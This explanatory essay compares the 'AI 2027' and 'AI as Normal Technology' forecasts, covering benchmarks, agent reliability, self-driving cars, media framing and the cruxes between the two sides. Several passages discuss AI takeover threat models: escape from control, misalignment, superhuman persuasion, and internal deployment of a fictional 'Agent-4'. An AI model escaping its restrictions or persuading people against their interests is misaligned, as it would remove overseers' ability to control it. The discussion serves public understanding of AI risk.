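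A harder exam would not necessarily show how much AI will change a profession. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because each request has a correct answer. Preparing a court filing is much harder to put in a benchmark because good lawyers can disagree about strategy, yet automating it would change the profession far more. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in programming and elsewhere, and conclude that AI researchers consistently overestimate the technology's practical effects.

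Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about forecasts. Forecasters need questions with clear answers, so they often choose narrow ones. The forecasting site Metaculus had a question about when machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans, which it defined by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave this a 95 percent chance of happening by 2040. The forecast did not surprise Narayanan and Kapoor, but they thought it revealed very little about whether AI would replace professional workers.

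Lifland allowed for this problem when he converted METR's time horizons into estimates for real work for AI 2027. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any such conversion can be trusted. They think the only sure method is to build the product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. When they wrote the essay, such studies generally found modest benefits, and AI helped people more often than it replaced them. The studies need repeating as the products of early 2025 improve, but the objection to exam scores doesn't depend on those findings.

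### Capability and reliability

A model may be able to do a task, but not every time. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the capability–reliability gap and consider it a major reason why AI agents have been slow to take over real work.

Two agents can each score 70 percent on a benchmark but differ in reliability. Suppose the first always succeeds at the same 70 tasks and always fails at the other 30. A company can give it those 70 tasks and keep the rest for people. The second has a 30 percent chance of failing any task. If a job consists of five tasks the first agent can do, the first agent always finishes it. The second has about a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of finishing it, and somebody has to check every step. Narayanan reported that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between the two cases.

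His team therefore measured reliability separately. They looked at how consistent an agent is, how well it copes with small changes in its surroundings, and whether it can tell that it has failed. They also looked at how bad its failures are, since a mistake that someone can undo matters less than a deleted customer database. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points, according to the keynote in AI as Normal Technology.

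Narayanan concluded that an agent can currently have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where mistakes have serious consequences, and working without supervision. A company could safely automate a high-stakes process with conventional software written for that process, or let a general-purpose agent help a person with it.

This is good evidence about why companies still supervise their agents, but weaker evidence that change will take decades. Reliability is largely a property of the AI system, and now that researchers are measuring it, they can train for it as they do for accuracy. Narayanan himself hopes it will continue to improve. More consistent models might also remove the reason for laws that require a human signature, although the laws will not disappear when the models improve.

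### Self-driving cars and teenagers

AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing against itself, needed about three hours of training to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. Better software lets a car drive in more realistic conditions, which produces better data, which developers use to improve the software. But this process took more than two decades. A driving mistake can kill someone, so developers could not run a million times more trials, as AlphaZero's developers did.

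Real streets also produce unexpected problems. Cars from the self-driving company Waymo once gathered in a parking lot in the middle of the night and kept honking at one another, annoying the neighbours. When Newman described this in 2025, some 20 years after the research behind Waymo's cars began, they still did not serve customers on motorways or in snow.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the argument well beyond cars. The developer of an agent that books travel cannot let it learn by making thousands of bad bookings, because the mistakes would waste too much money even though they wouldn't kill anyone. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, and companies may refuse to share the rest, so developers may have to repeat the learning process in each industry, or even in each firm. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy often requires experiments on people, and Narayanan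 and Kapoor don't think societies should allow AI developers to scale those up rapidly. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra separated two causes of delay: developers have to wait for the data, and people may not want to be test subjects while the system still has faults.

Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, in July 2025. He pointed out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours, so any natural limit on how fast something can learn to drive must be very high. AI takes longer because it has poor data efficiency, meaning it learns less from each example. Alexander expects data efficiency to improve with more computing power and better methods, and he sees no reason why it should stop at the human level. He applies the same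 argument to social knowledge. ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and an AI that learned efficiently enough could learn a great deal from them.

Alexander is right that the history of self-driving cars does not set a minimum learning time, because the two decades they took reflect the methods available then. His comparison with a teenager who learns to drive in ten hours slightly overstates how fast people learn, since a 17-year-old has already spent 17 years learning how objects and people move. But an AI can also start with general training, so the comparison still supports his point that ten hours of practice can be enough for a learner with the right background.

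Once a car has learned to drive, its developer still has to show that it is safe, which takes many miles because fatal crashes are rare. If human drivers kill someone about once every 100 million miles, a self-driving car needs to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is safer. Learning from less data does not reduce that number. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover the distance in 300 days, so this need not take decades. But a city would have to allow all 10,000 cars onto its streets before anyone had shown that they were safer.

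Cotra's second cause, people's reluctance, has proved hard to overcome. In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues cited opposition to self-driving cars as an example of resistance to a technology that is already safer than human drivers. This supports the prediction that adoption lags behind capability. But it undercuts the essay's suggestion that the lag is mainly a sensible precaution, and Kapoor and colleagues treat the lag as a problem to fix. Data efficiency may remove much of the delay in developing products, particularly where mistakes do little harm, but it would not by itself overcome people's reluctance.

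### The thesis as restated in September 2025

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to the essay that restates its thesis. They argue that a long chain of causes connects an improvement in AI to its effects on society, and that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when researchers develop it. In their view, this gives individuals, companies and governments many points at which to intervene, and less reason to worry about how fast capabilities improve.

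Many of the limits on what AI can do also lie outside the AI system. Improving a model's design does not give it access to a hospital's records or shorten a clinical trial. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect their framework to hold even if AI begins to improve itself, although they acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case. Narayanan was somewhat more cautious in Seoul, where he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity, such as self-improvement, makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones.

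The prediction of slow change does not require capabilities to stop improving, so an impressive new model is no evidence against it. Narayanan argues that today's models could already transform the economy, and that if AI progress stopped tomorrow, firms would still spend a couple of decades making the models more dependable, connecting them to existing systems and changing the rules that prohibit their use. In his view, no country will win a race to AGI the way the United States won the race to the atomic bomb, because no single level of capability would unlock the economic benefits.

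Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find this almost tautological. It becomes more controversial when one asks what counts as deployment. In AI 2027, the trouble begins inside OpenBrain, which uses Agent-4 for its own research long before the public sees it. One could call that deployment too, so that harm still arises at deployment, but the firm needs no new customers or laws to put the model to work, and few steps separate building it from the harm. Alexander similarly argued that AI companies face little regulation and are extremely good at using AI, so the usual obstacles barely slow them down. The four-stage model is therefore much more convincing about accountants and hospitals than about the companies that make AI.

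The thesis also combines the argument that better models will not by themselves overcome the barriers to economic change with the argument that people can control AI without first solving alignment. Readers can accept either argument without the other. Someone persuaded by the history of electricity, for example, might still worry about what a capable AI could do.

### What people would do all day

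Narayanan and Kapoor compare the shift towards specifying and supervising AI's work to the Industrial Revolution. Most jobs once consisted of manual labour, but much of what factory workers do today is programming and monitoring machines and dealing with breakdowns. The essay also cites Karen Levy's research on truck drivers, who inspect their vehicles, secure and guard the freight, make repairs and deal with customers and paperwork as well as driving. Even if motorway driving were automated, most of those other tasks would not be automated until much later.

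Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can vouch for. In Seoul, he estimated that writing code was perhaps a third of the work even before AI. On that figure, a team whose coding became instantaneous could produce about one and a half times as much, since the rest of the work would take as long as before. He thinks the rest may even be growing, because more code means more decisions and more to check. He says the engineer becomes something like a crane operator, controlling a machine that does the heavy lifting.

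Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control, since badly supervised AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. They also expect automated tasks to become cheap and people to move on to tasks that AI cannot yet do. AGI is commonly defined as AI that can perform every economically valuable task. Under that definition, AGI keeps moving further away, because other tasks become valuable each time AI takes some over.

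Most of this fits what has happened so far. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) quoted the AI researcher François Chollet, who said AI still could not do any job that existed in 2022 from beginning to end. The evidence on particular occupations is less consistent. *AI as Normal Technology* mentioned substantial job losses among translators, but by July 2026 Narayanan was saying that translator employment had stayed roughly stable.

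The long-run prediction depends on whether human supervision remains worth paying for. It isn't in chess, where a person working with a program can hardly do better than play whatever the program suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the speed of calculation that chess requires, and think few other tasks are like it. If they are wrong, AI might eventually specify and check work better than people do, and companies would have less and less reason to pay people to supervise it.

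### Can events prove it wrong?

The AI 2027 team faults the normal-technology view for lacking dated scenarios, and undated predictions are hard to refute. AI as Normal Technology also leaves out military AI, partly because much of it is secret. Narayanan and Kapoor don't predict what the adaptation stage will look like in any industry, and they think no one can predict AI's social effects over even the next three to five years.

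Narayanan and Kapoor think the future depends on choices people have not made yet, which could still lead to radically different outcomes, including the one in AI 2027. They try to be specific only where they believe they can be. They find support for this in Kokotajlo's 2021 post. He conceded in a discussion with one of them that its predictions about social effects, unlike those about the technology, mostly pointed in the wrong direction.

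This is a fair reason not to write a month-by-month story about 2035, but a poor one for withholding rough probabilities, which forecasters use when the outcome is uncertain. Without probabilities, it is also harder to tell whether the forecast has failed. Newman reduced the essay to a prediction that nobody will find a fast route to AI so general and intelligent that it no longer behaves like past technologies, and a choice to keep people in charge and not neglect safety. If companies handed control to AI and things went badly, Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that they had advised against it.

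The view still rules out AI taking over a large part of the economy within a few years, or a new model leading to a sudden jump in productivity before firms have had time to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that existing tests do not settle this. In one study, for example, the most an AI could persuade someone to do was give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. But they admit that their prediction needs more precise wording, since an AI might win just by being more patient.

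Economic figures so far do little to favour one forecast over the other. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5 percent, as the normal-technology view would suggest. But AI 2027 does not expect its superhuman coder until 2027, so an ordinary economy in early 2026 is little evidence against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong, because the parts of their view depend on one another. They want to find out early, so in 2025 they planned to turn their project for testing AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a warning system that shows when agents become capable enough to transform particular kinds of work. A year later Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan founded STABL, a nonprofit research organisation that plans to test regularly whether AI can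 carry out long, open-ended tasks, including AI research. These tests could show that AI has become capable of transforming an industry, but researchers will have to follow the firms that use it to find out whether the transformation then takes decades.

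## Why did this pair replace the argument between doomers and dismissers?

For about two years before April 2025, the loudest public argument about AI was between people who warned that it might kill everyone and people who thought those warnings were hype. AI 2027 continued the warnings, with extinction as one of its endings, but added dates and a plot. AI as Normal Technology changed the other side more, by giving people who distrusted the warnings a position that didn't require them to call AI weak.

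### The argument of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement that called for giving the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023).

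The pause letter assumed that AI was already strong, repeating OpenAI's claim that its systems were becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. It asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might outsmart and replace them. Narayanan and Kapoor objected in an AI Snake Oil post, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They wrote that exams designed for humans reveal little about how useful a model is, an argument they would repeat in 2025. They also complained that the letter described speculative versions of each risk and ignored those already hurting people. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 articles of financial advice and later found errors in 41 of them. Narayanan and Kapoor called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that makes a product sound more powerful than it is and so helps the company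 selling it.

Narayanan made a similar case with Lazar and Howard in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the day the extinction statement came out. They acknowledged that extinction risk had gone mainstream that year, but argued that the greatest risks from technology come from the people who control it. Other critics denied that the systems could think at all. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender compared chatbots to the fortune-telling toy Magic 8 Ball, only enormous, arguing that chatbots produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason.

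In December 2024 the technology journalist Casey Newton reduced the AI debate to two camps in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. One camp held that AI "is fake and sucks", and the other, which included Newton, held that it is real and dangerous. According to Newton, the first camp believed that language models could never become superintelligent because they only predict text, that making the models bigger was bringing smaller and smaller gains, and that AI companies would probably never earn back their investment.

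Several sceptics rejected this description. Marcus called it a false dichotomy in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism* and pointed out that sceptics tend to document AI's risks. According to Willison (2024), Benjamin Riley counted at least nine kinds of sceptic in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*. Someone could easily think that AI was both overrated and dangerous. Hanna and Bender, for example, thought AI had no understanding, but they also blamed it for wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing and health care.

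Evidence rarely settled this argument. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had published simple questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-4 answered them correctly, which Newton took as a sign that the critics were focusing on the wrong thing. Marcus replied that developers had trained newer models on his published examples, and that the models still failed on slight variations. Scott Alexander had described the pattern in 2022. A critic finds a task that supposedly requires true intelligence, a larger model does it, and the critic finds a harder one.

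### How the two documents became a pair

Within weeks, commentators were setting the two documents against each other. Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a public debate on 6 May 2025 in which Kapoor argued against the AI 2027 side. In June, Ethan Zuckerman discussed both documents in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird*. Joshua Rothman contrasted them in The New Yorker. In August, Ezra Klein used them in The New York Times to represent "two different visions of how these next years will unfold", as the political scientist Henry Farrell noted in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*.

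The New York Times ran two more opinion pieces on the normal-technology essay at about the same time, one by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, with Selina Xu, and the other by David Wallace-Wells. In early September, The Economist published an article on what would happen if AI were just a "normal" technology. Narayanan and Kapoor listed this coverage in AI as Normal Technology, but described only Rothman's article as a comparison of the two documents. The list shows that the essay had become a standard reference for people who write about AI for a living, though it doesn't measure what the public thought.

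In July 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote that circumstances seemed to have cast the two teams as foils, with Narayanan and Kapoor known for saying AI would be slow and the AI Futures Project for saying it would be fast. Alexander and his colleagues thought this a little too simple but close to the truth. By September, Narayanan and Kapoor were calling AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology the most widely discussed frameworks for thinking about AI's future, and acknowledged that readers might be uncomfortable with how far apart the two were.

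### Explanations for the change

Better models are the most obvious explanation. Newton's article appeared four months before either document, when ChatGPT already had 300 million weekly users, and he argued that so many people would not keep using something worthless. Read's *The A.I. backlash backlash* describes the article as an early sign that people were turning against the habit of dismissing AI. In August 2025 Klein complained that in some corners of the internet it had become gauche to respond to AI with anything but dismissiveness or anger (quoted in Currier 2025). So dismissal was already losing support before the two documents appeared. That explains why critics of the extinction warnings needed a new position, but not why they chose the one in *AI as Normal Technology*.

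The timing helped a great deal. Other writers had already made both cases. "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in 2024 that progress towards superintelligence would be rapid, and Farrell finds much of the normal-technology argument in a 2023 paper by Ramani and Wang. In April 2025 a columnist could find long, serious versions of both cases, published within a fortnight of each other. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute much of their essay's success to luck, since the date of a Knight Institute symposium had determined when it came out.

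Concreteness helps explain the success of AI 2027, but AI as Normal Technology has no dated scenario. It did have a memorable name. Paul Ohm, who reviewed it for Jotwell, thought the phrase could unite people who disagreed about a great deal, from scholars of racial bias to state legislators. He also liked that it put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will be unlike every earlier technology. Yet Ohm himself thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and pay too little attention to the power of technology companies. Such a broad label is useful for building a coalition, but it makes it hard to tell how many supporters accept the paper's argument.

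Journalists' preference for two opposing sides explains less of the change. Newton had already divided the field in two, and critics had complained about it. Narayanan told machine-learning researchers in July 2026 that two narratives had been competing since AI began. If people always want two sides, their preference can explain why there was a pair in 2025, but not why the sides changed.

A better explanation is that the new pair disagreed about things people could observe. Nobody can measure whether a chatbot truly understands a sentence, but researchers can measure the length of the tasks AI can complete, and economists can ask firms what they use it for. The evidence has brought less agreement than one might hope. Narayanan and Kapoor observed in September 2025 that the two sides could not agree even on how fast AI was already spreading, and that each seemed to grow more certain as more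 data came out. Still, researchers can use a dispute about adoption rates to decide what to measure next.

Narayanan and Kapoor also changed their subject in 2025, from the present-day failures of AI to its effects over the medium term. Ohm points out that the title of their 2024 book, AI Snake Oil, which sounds purely dismissive, fits only half of the book. The snake oil was mainly software that claims to predict which defendants will reoffend or which applicants will make good employees. They were already optimistic about language models. Their reputation as debunkers probably made it easier for sceptical readers to follow them, though nobody has shown this directly. They renamed their newsletter only in September, after the essay's success, so the new name resulted from the shift rather than causing it.

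*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that *AI as Normal Technology* is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Newton had earlier made a similar point about scepticism, calling its comforts phony. This probably explains some of the essay's appeal, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. People can also find a prediction of superintelligence exciting, or flattering if they work on it.

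Better models seem to have weakened the old dismissive position, and AI as Normal Technology happened to appear at the right time, with a good title, to replace it. Its pairing with AI 2027 then lasted because the two disagreed about questions that each new model and survey could help answer.

### GPT-5 and the summer of 2025

Reactions to OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 show how loosely some readers held these views. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something like a conversation with a "PhD-level expert" on any subject. When many users were disappointed, Arc Digital's *The Third Algorithm* concluded that the hype about AGI had begun to falter. In *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, Read used the phrase as a criticism. He wrote that OpenAI liked to present itself as a new kind of company, but that nothing was more normal in Silicon Valley than customers distraught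 over the redesign of a product they were addicted to.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not welcome the people who adopted their view after GPT-5's release. They asked how good those people's evidence could have been if a single product release changed their minds about where AI was heading. They also considered GPT-5 partly a success. It chose automatically between a quick model and a slower, better one that reasons step by step. Hardly anyone had been selecting the slower model by hand, so many more people now used it. Narayanan and Kapoor took this as a sign that AI companies were starting to do the slow work of making products usable.

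They were perhaps a little too strict. AI 2027 depends on rapid progress, so a weak model would be evidence against it, and a reader who saw the two documents as the main alternatives could reasonably shift somewhat towards AI as Normal Technology. But GPT-5 was not especially weak. Progress on METR's time horizons up to GPT-5 was close to the pace of a typical run of the AI 2027 model, so the readers who changed sides were reacting to the gap between the product and its advertising.

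### What the new pair left out

The old positions did not disappear, even if they no longer set the terms of debate in the major newspapers. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer still described language models as programs that return whatever text an algorithm rates as likely, and complained that people who make the most extreme claims about AI had won the news cycle without admitting it. *Nothing To See Here* quotes Dan Kagan-Kans's criticism that the political left was waiting for an AI bubble to burst when it should have been preparing for AI or regulating it. He reasoned that if AI is fake, the only thing left to do is say so.

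Extinction warnings also returned. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in autumn 2026 resignations and new warnings from people close to the AI companies put the subject back in the news. These warnings fit on the AI 2027 side, but they show a limit of framing the debate around the two forecasts. The book's title is a claim about what happens after someone builds superintelligence, whether that takes three years or fifty, so slow adoption of AI by accounting firms is not evidence against it. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with a separate argument, that people can keep control of AI systems without first solving alignment. Readers who know their essay only for predicting slow change may not realize that it needs this second argument to answer the extinction warnings.

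Other writers thought the pair missed what was strangest about AI. Zuckerman was deeply sympathetic to the normal-technology argument. He noted that Hinton had once said hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet the Mayo Clinic, which uses more than 250 AI models, now employed 55 percent more of them. But the word "normal" worried him. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered questions on almost any subject with claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci suspected a mistake in the hidden instructions that xAI sends to Grok with every question. Zuckerman had been programming for 40 years and was used to computers that did exactly what he told them, even when his instructions were wrong. He preferred to call these AI products "weird" because companies now have to coax them into behaving.

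Narayanan and Kapoor's point that even cars had unpredictable effects only partly answers Zuckerman's objection. Nobody foresaw what cars would do to cities, but a driver who turned the wheel left could expect the car to go left. Zuckerman objected that the makers of a chatbot cannot be nearly as sure what it will do. This matters for the normal-technology view, in which people supervise AI at work, because a machine is harder to supervise if it fails in ways nobody anticipated.

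Farrell summed up the existing debate as "speed and shoggoths", meaning how soon AI would transform the world and whether it would have dangerous aims of its own. Shoggoths are monsters in H.P. Lovecraft's fiction who rebel against their masters. Farrell proposed instead treating AI as a social technology, like a market or a bureaucracy. A market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into prices, a bureaucracy condenses people's lives into categories it can process, and a language model does something similar with written culture. All three are useful, but they can crush individuals without having any aims of their own.

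On this view, the rupture that some people expect from superintelligence began with the Industrial Revolution and has continued since. New technologies spread slowly, in part because people fight over who will gain from them. Farrell complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about what AI will do to politics and society. He is right that this is a gap, and he admits that social scientists aren't ready to fill it either. But his approach barely addresses whether AI can automate AI research, so someone worried about AI 2027 would still need an answer to that. Farrell says his approach isn't a compromise between the two documents, though he finds it much easier to reach from the normal-technology side.

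### The dispute over a middle ground

Many readers who found both documents partly persuasive looked for a position between them. In *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*, Belshaw quotes a commentator who thought AI might reach something like AGI in coding, text and video but remain a normal technology for physical tasks and complex reasoning.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such mixtures work. They see the two documents as different, internally coherent accounts of how technology affects society, and warn that combining pieces of both may produce an inconsistent view. They also say that only people in Silicon Valley could mistake their view for scepticism, since their expectations about AI's effect on work are towards the high end of what economists predict. They suggest that AI as Normal Technology may already be the moderate position some readers want.

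One reader reached a similar conclusion from the other direction. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* asks how anyone could call it normal for company heads to leave most big decisions to AI, as Narayanan imagined in an interview. A commenter replied that a chief executive could get such help from many separate, narrow systems, without anything close to AGI. The exchange suggests that the two camps may agree more about what AI will eventually do than the titles of their forecasts imply.

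The warning against mixing the two forecasts is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that a reader can accept their economic argument without the one about safety. Someone can also believe that AI will transform research inside AI companies long before it transforms hospitals, because the two face different obstacles. The warning makes more sense for dates. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI research will automate itself and lead to superintelligence by 2030, and a 50% chance that change will take until 2060. The average is 2045, a year when nothing special happens in either forecast. That person is unsure which forecast is right and should prepare for both, not for a moderate third one.

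### Where the pairing stands in late 2026

People still use the two positions to organise other arguments. Thompson wrote in May 2026 that the most urgent disputes about AI policy were really disagreements about whether AI is normal. In September, theahura (2026) argued in *AI is not a normal technology* that the remaining question was whether AI will eventually do everything a human can do, but better. Having heard no good reason to think it won't, theahura said the burden of proof should now fall on those who say there are things AI cannot do. Ohm had placed that burden on the other side three months earlier, drawing on the history of technology, while theahura drew on the recent history of AI models.

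In his July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan told researchers that the choice between the two narratives had once been academic but was now "an acutely practical question". If AI will replace nearly all human work within a few years, it may make sense to earn money as fast as possible before one's skills lose their value, as he said many people in Silicon Valley were doing. But if AI will amplify what people can do, he warned, those who chose money over learning will have wasted perhaps the best opportunity in history to build skills.

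He did not dwell on the harm the opposite mistake does. Someone who spends five years learning skills that AI then makes worthless will wish they had saved more money. Most people can do some saving and some learning, so they can act sensibly without picking a side.

Narayanan also framed the question slightly differently from the way it was framed in April 2025, asking whether AI would replace people or help them rather than how fast it would change the world. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) took this further in October, arguing that AI could develop in several directions and that researchers were putting too much effort into automating all human labour and too little into tools that make people more capable. On that view, the outcome depends partly on what researchers decide to build, so people cannot settle the question by forecasting alone.

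By November, people who had never feared superintelligence were criticizing the word "normal". The education writer Audrey Watters gave a talk on 23 November about refusing it. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026) noted how different the word is, at least rhetorically, from "snake oil". Earlier that month, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) had told a meeting of historians that people were adopting AI in the most normal way imaginable, so normal that it was boring.

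## Which disagreements separate the two sides?

A belief is a crux for someone if changing it would change their conclusion. Suppose two people disagree about whether to fly or take the train, and they argue about which has better coffee. If neither would change the booking after losing that argument, the coffee is not a crux. AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology disagree about many things, and this test helps find the few that matter. A belief can also be a crux for only one side. Debate then gets frustrating, because that side keeps returning to a point that the other could concede without changing its conclusion.

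### The exchange of summer 2025

Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project in July 2025 attacked six theses that he found in the normal-technology essay:

- Advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.
- There are strict speed limits on AI progress.
- Superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.
- Control is enough to keep AI's risks down, even without alignment.
- Some risks are "speculative", and governments can give them less priority.
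- Nobody needs to prepare yet for dangers that are not immediate.

Narayanan and Kapoor declined to answer Alexander point by point. They wrote in their September guide, published in AI as Normal Technology, that he had mostly talked past them because his cruxes were quite different from theirs. They preferred moderated conversations, where each side can ask stupid questions and have them edited out later.

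The two sides argue past each other about speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if research might show that it is really zero. They think catastrophic misalignment is more like an asteroid strike than a nuclear war. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question, but no measurement could settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. Alexander answered that estimates of nuclear war depend on judgement too. On Metaculus, the middle half of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 percent. He also compared the essay's attitude to that of people who discounted COVID in early March 2020 because predictions of a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions.

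Alexander's nuclear figures show that forecasters disagree, but not that research could resolve the disagreement, so the distinction still holds. His COVID comparison is stronger. Astronomers have time to wait for better measurements of an asteroid that is seven years away, but if research on misalignment takes longer than building dangerous AI, governments have to act before they know the answer. This disagreement is therefore largely about timing, and settling the definition of "speculative" would not resolve it.

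The sixth thesis also depends on timing. Alexander could not get dates from Narayanan and Kapoor, so he guessed from their analogy with industrialisation and electricity that they expected 50 to 100 years to pass before anything more radical happened. He argued that people should start preparing now even on that timeline, just as they wish earlier generations had acted on climate change and antibiotic resistance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can usefully prepare that far ahead, but they support some precautions now, and Alexander called them "maybe 75% allies".

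### Why self-improvement matters more to one side

Alexander called recursive self-improvement the key disagreement and was surprised that the essay treated it as a side issue. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in AI as Normal Technology that they should have been more explicit. They don't expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because it wouldn't remove the obstacles outside the AI system. They also think researchers are nowhere near achieving it, but they say their argument doesn't depend on that.

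Alexander's forecast depends more on automated research than Narayanan and Kapoor's does. If he came to believe that automated researchers would speed up progress only slightly, he would have to give up the nine-month takeoff and most of the case for urgency. Narayanan and Kapoor would still expect hospitals and law firms to take decades to change, even if they came to believe that automated research was a year away.

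This oversimplifies a little, since Narayanan and Kapoor admit that self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. Their reply works only if the obstacles remain outside the AI company. A company that could learn everything it needed from its own experiments and simulations would not need to wait for the outside world before building far more capable AI.

### Sorting the disagreements

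The table applies the test to the questions that come up most often.

| Question | Would the answer change the AI 2027 authors' conclusion? | Would it change Narayanan and Kapoor's? |
|---|---|---|
| Does progress come in sudden jumps? | No. Their model contains no jumps | No. They expect slow effects even after a jump in methods |
| Will AI reach top scores on today's benchmarks? | No. They expect it, and add time for what the benchmarks leave out | No. They think benchmarks reveal little about useful work |
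| Is the latest model a disappointment? | It might move their dates | No |
| Do the limits that matter lie inside or outside AI companies? | Yes. Outside limits could stall the takeoff | Yes. Without outside limits, better AI could change the world quickly |
| Are a few fast adopters enough? | Yes. The story needs only AI companies, governments and armed forces | Yes. Slow adoption elsewhere would give little protection |
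| Can control work without alignment? | Yes. Catastrophe would be much less likely | Yes. Their case about safety depends on it |
| Is human performance near a ceiling? | Only partly | Yes. Control would be much harder if it isn't |

The two sides disagree about how much warning people will get, but not about whether progress will be continuous. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts a gradual increase in automated research instead of "a singular, discontinuous moment", and Alexander agreed with that prediction. But he wrote for the AI Futures Project that exponential curves are continuous, and so is the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down. Continuous progress can still be too fast for people to react to.

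Record benchmark scores can also be misread as support for AI 2027, when Narayanan and Kapoor expect them too. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they compare AI research to climbing a mountain and finding that each apparent summit is a false one. They think researchers are right to replace a benchmark after learning what it failed to measure, though critics call this moving the goalposts.

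The human ceiling is the only question in the table that matters much more to Narayanan and Kapoor than to their opponents. They write that controlling AI would be far easier if AI systems were not meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded. Alexander would still worry if AI could never surpass the best humans. He points out that companies could mass-produce minds as capable as Einstein or Machiavelli and run them at many times the speed of human thought.

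### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the scale of intelligence that people who fear superintelligence often picture, with mice at one end, humans further along and AI far beyond. They argue that nobody can measure intelligence across species on a single scale, and that the thing to measure is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Human bodies and brains have barely changed since prehistoric times, but people can now alter the climate because they have better knowledge and tools. In that sense, they write, modern humans are already "superintelligent" compared with their ancestors.

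Narayanan and Kapoor split the fear of losing control into two steps. First, AI becomes more capable and so acquires more power. Then powerful AI acts against people. They accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they would rather stop a very capable system from gaining power. People worried about superintelligence doubt that anyone can do that, so they try to ensure that the system will use its power well. After the public debate of May 2025, Kalish called this difference the heart of the disagreement.

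Alexander responded by citing a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the usual arguments against superintelligence to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. Size is also hard to define, since it is unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person. But such puzzles matter only in close cases, and everyone can agree that a jumbo jet is larger than a person. Likewise, Alexander wrote, it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew.

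Alexander is right that a vague concept can be clear at the extremes, but his reply doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power. A jumbo jet is much larger than its pilot, and the pilot still steers it. To refute their argument, Alexander needs to show that a sufficiently capable AI would escape its restrictions, which is a question about control rather than the meaning of "intelligence".

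### Is human performance near a ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that fast calculation helps less in most real-world tasks than it does in chess, so AI's superiority at chess is a poor guide to its performance elsewhere. They expect many other areas to have high "irreducible error", the error that no forecaster can remove because the outcome depends partly on chance.

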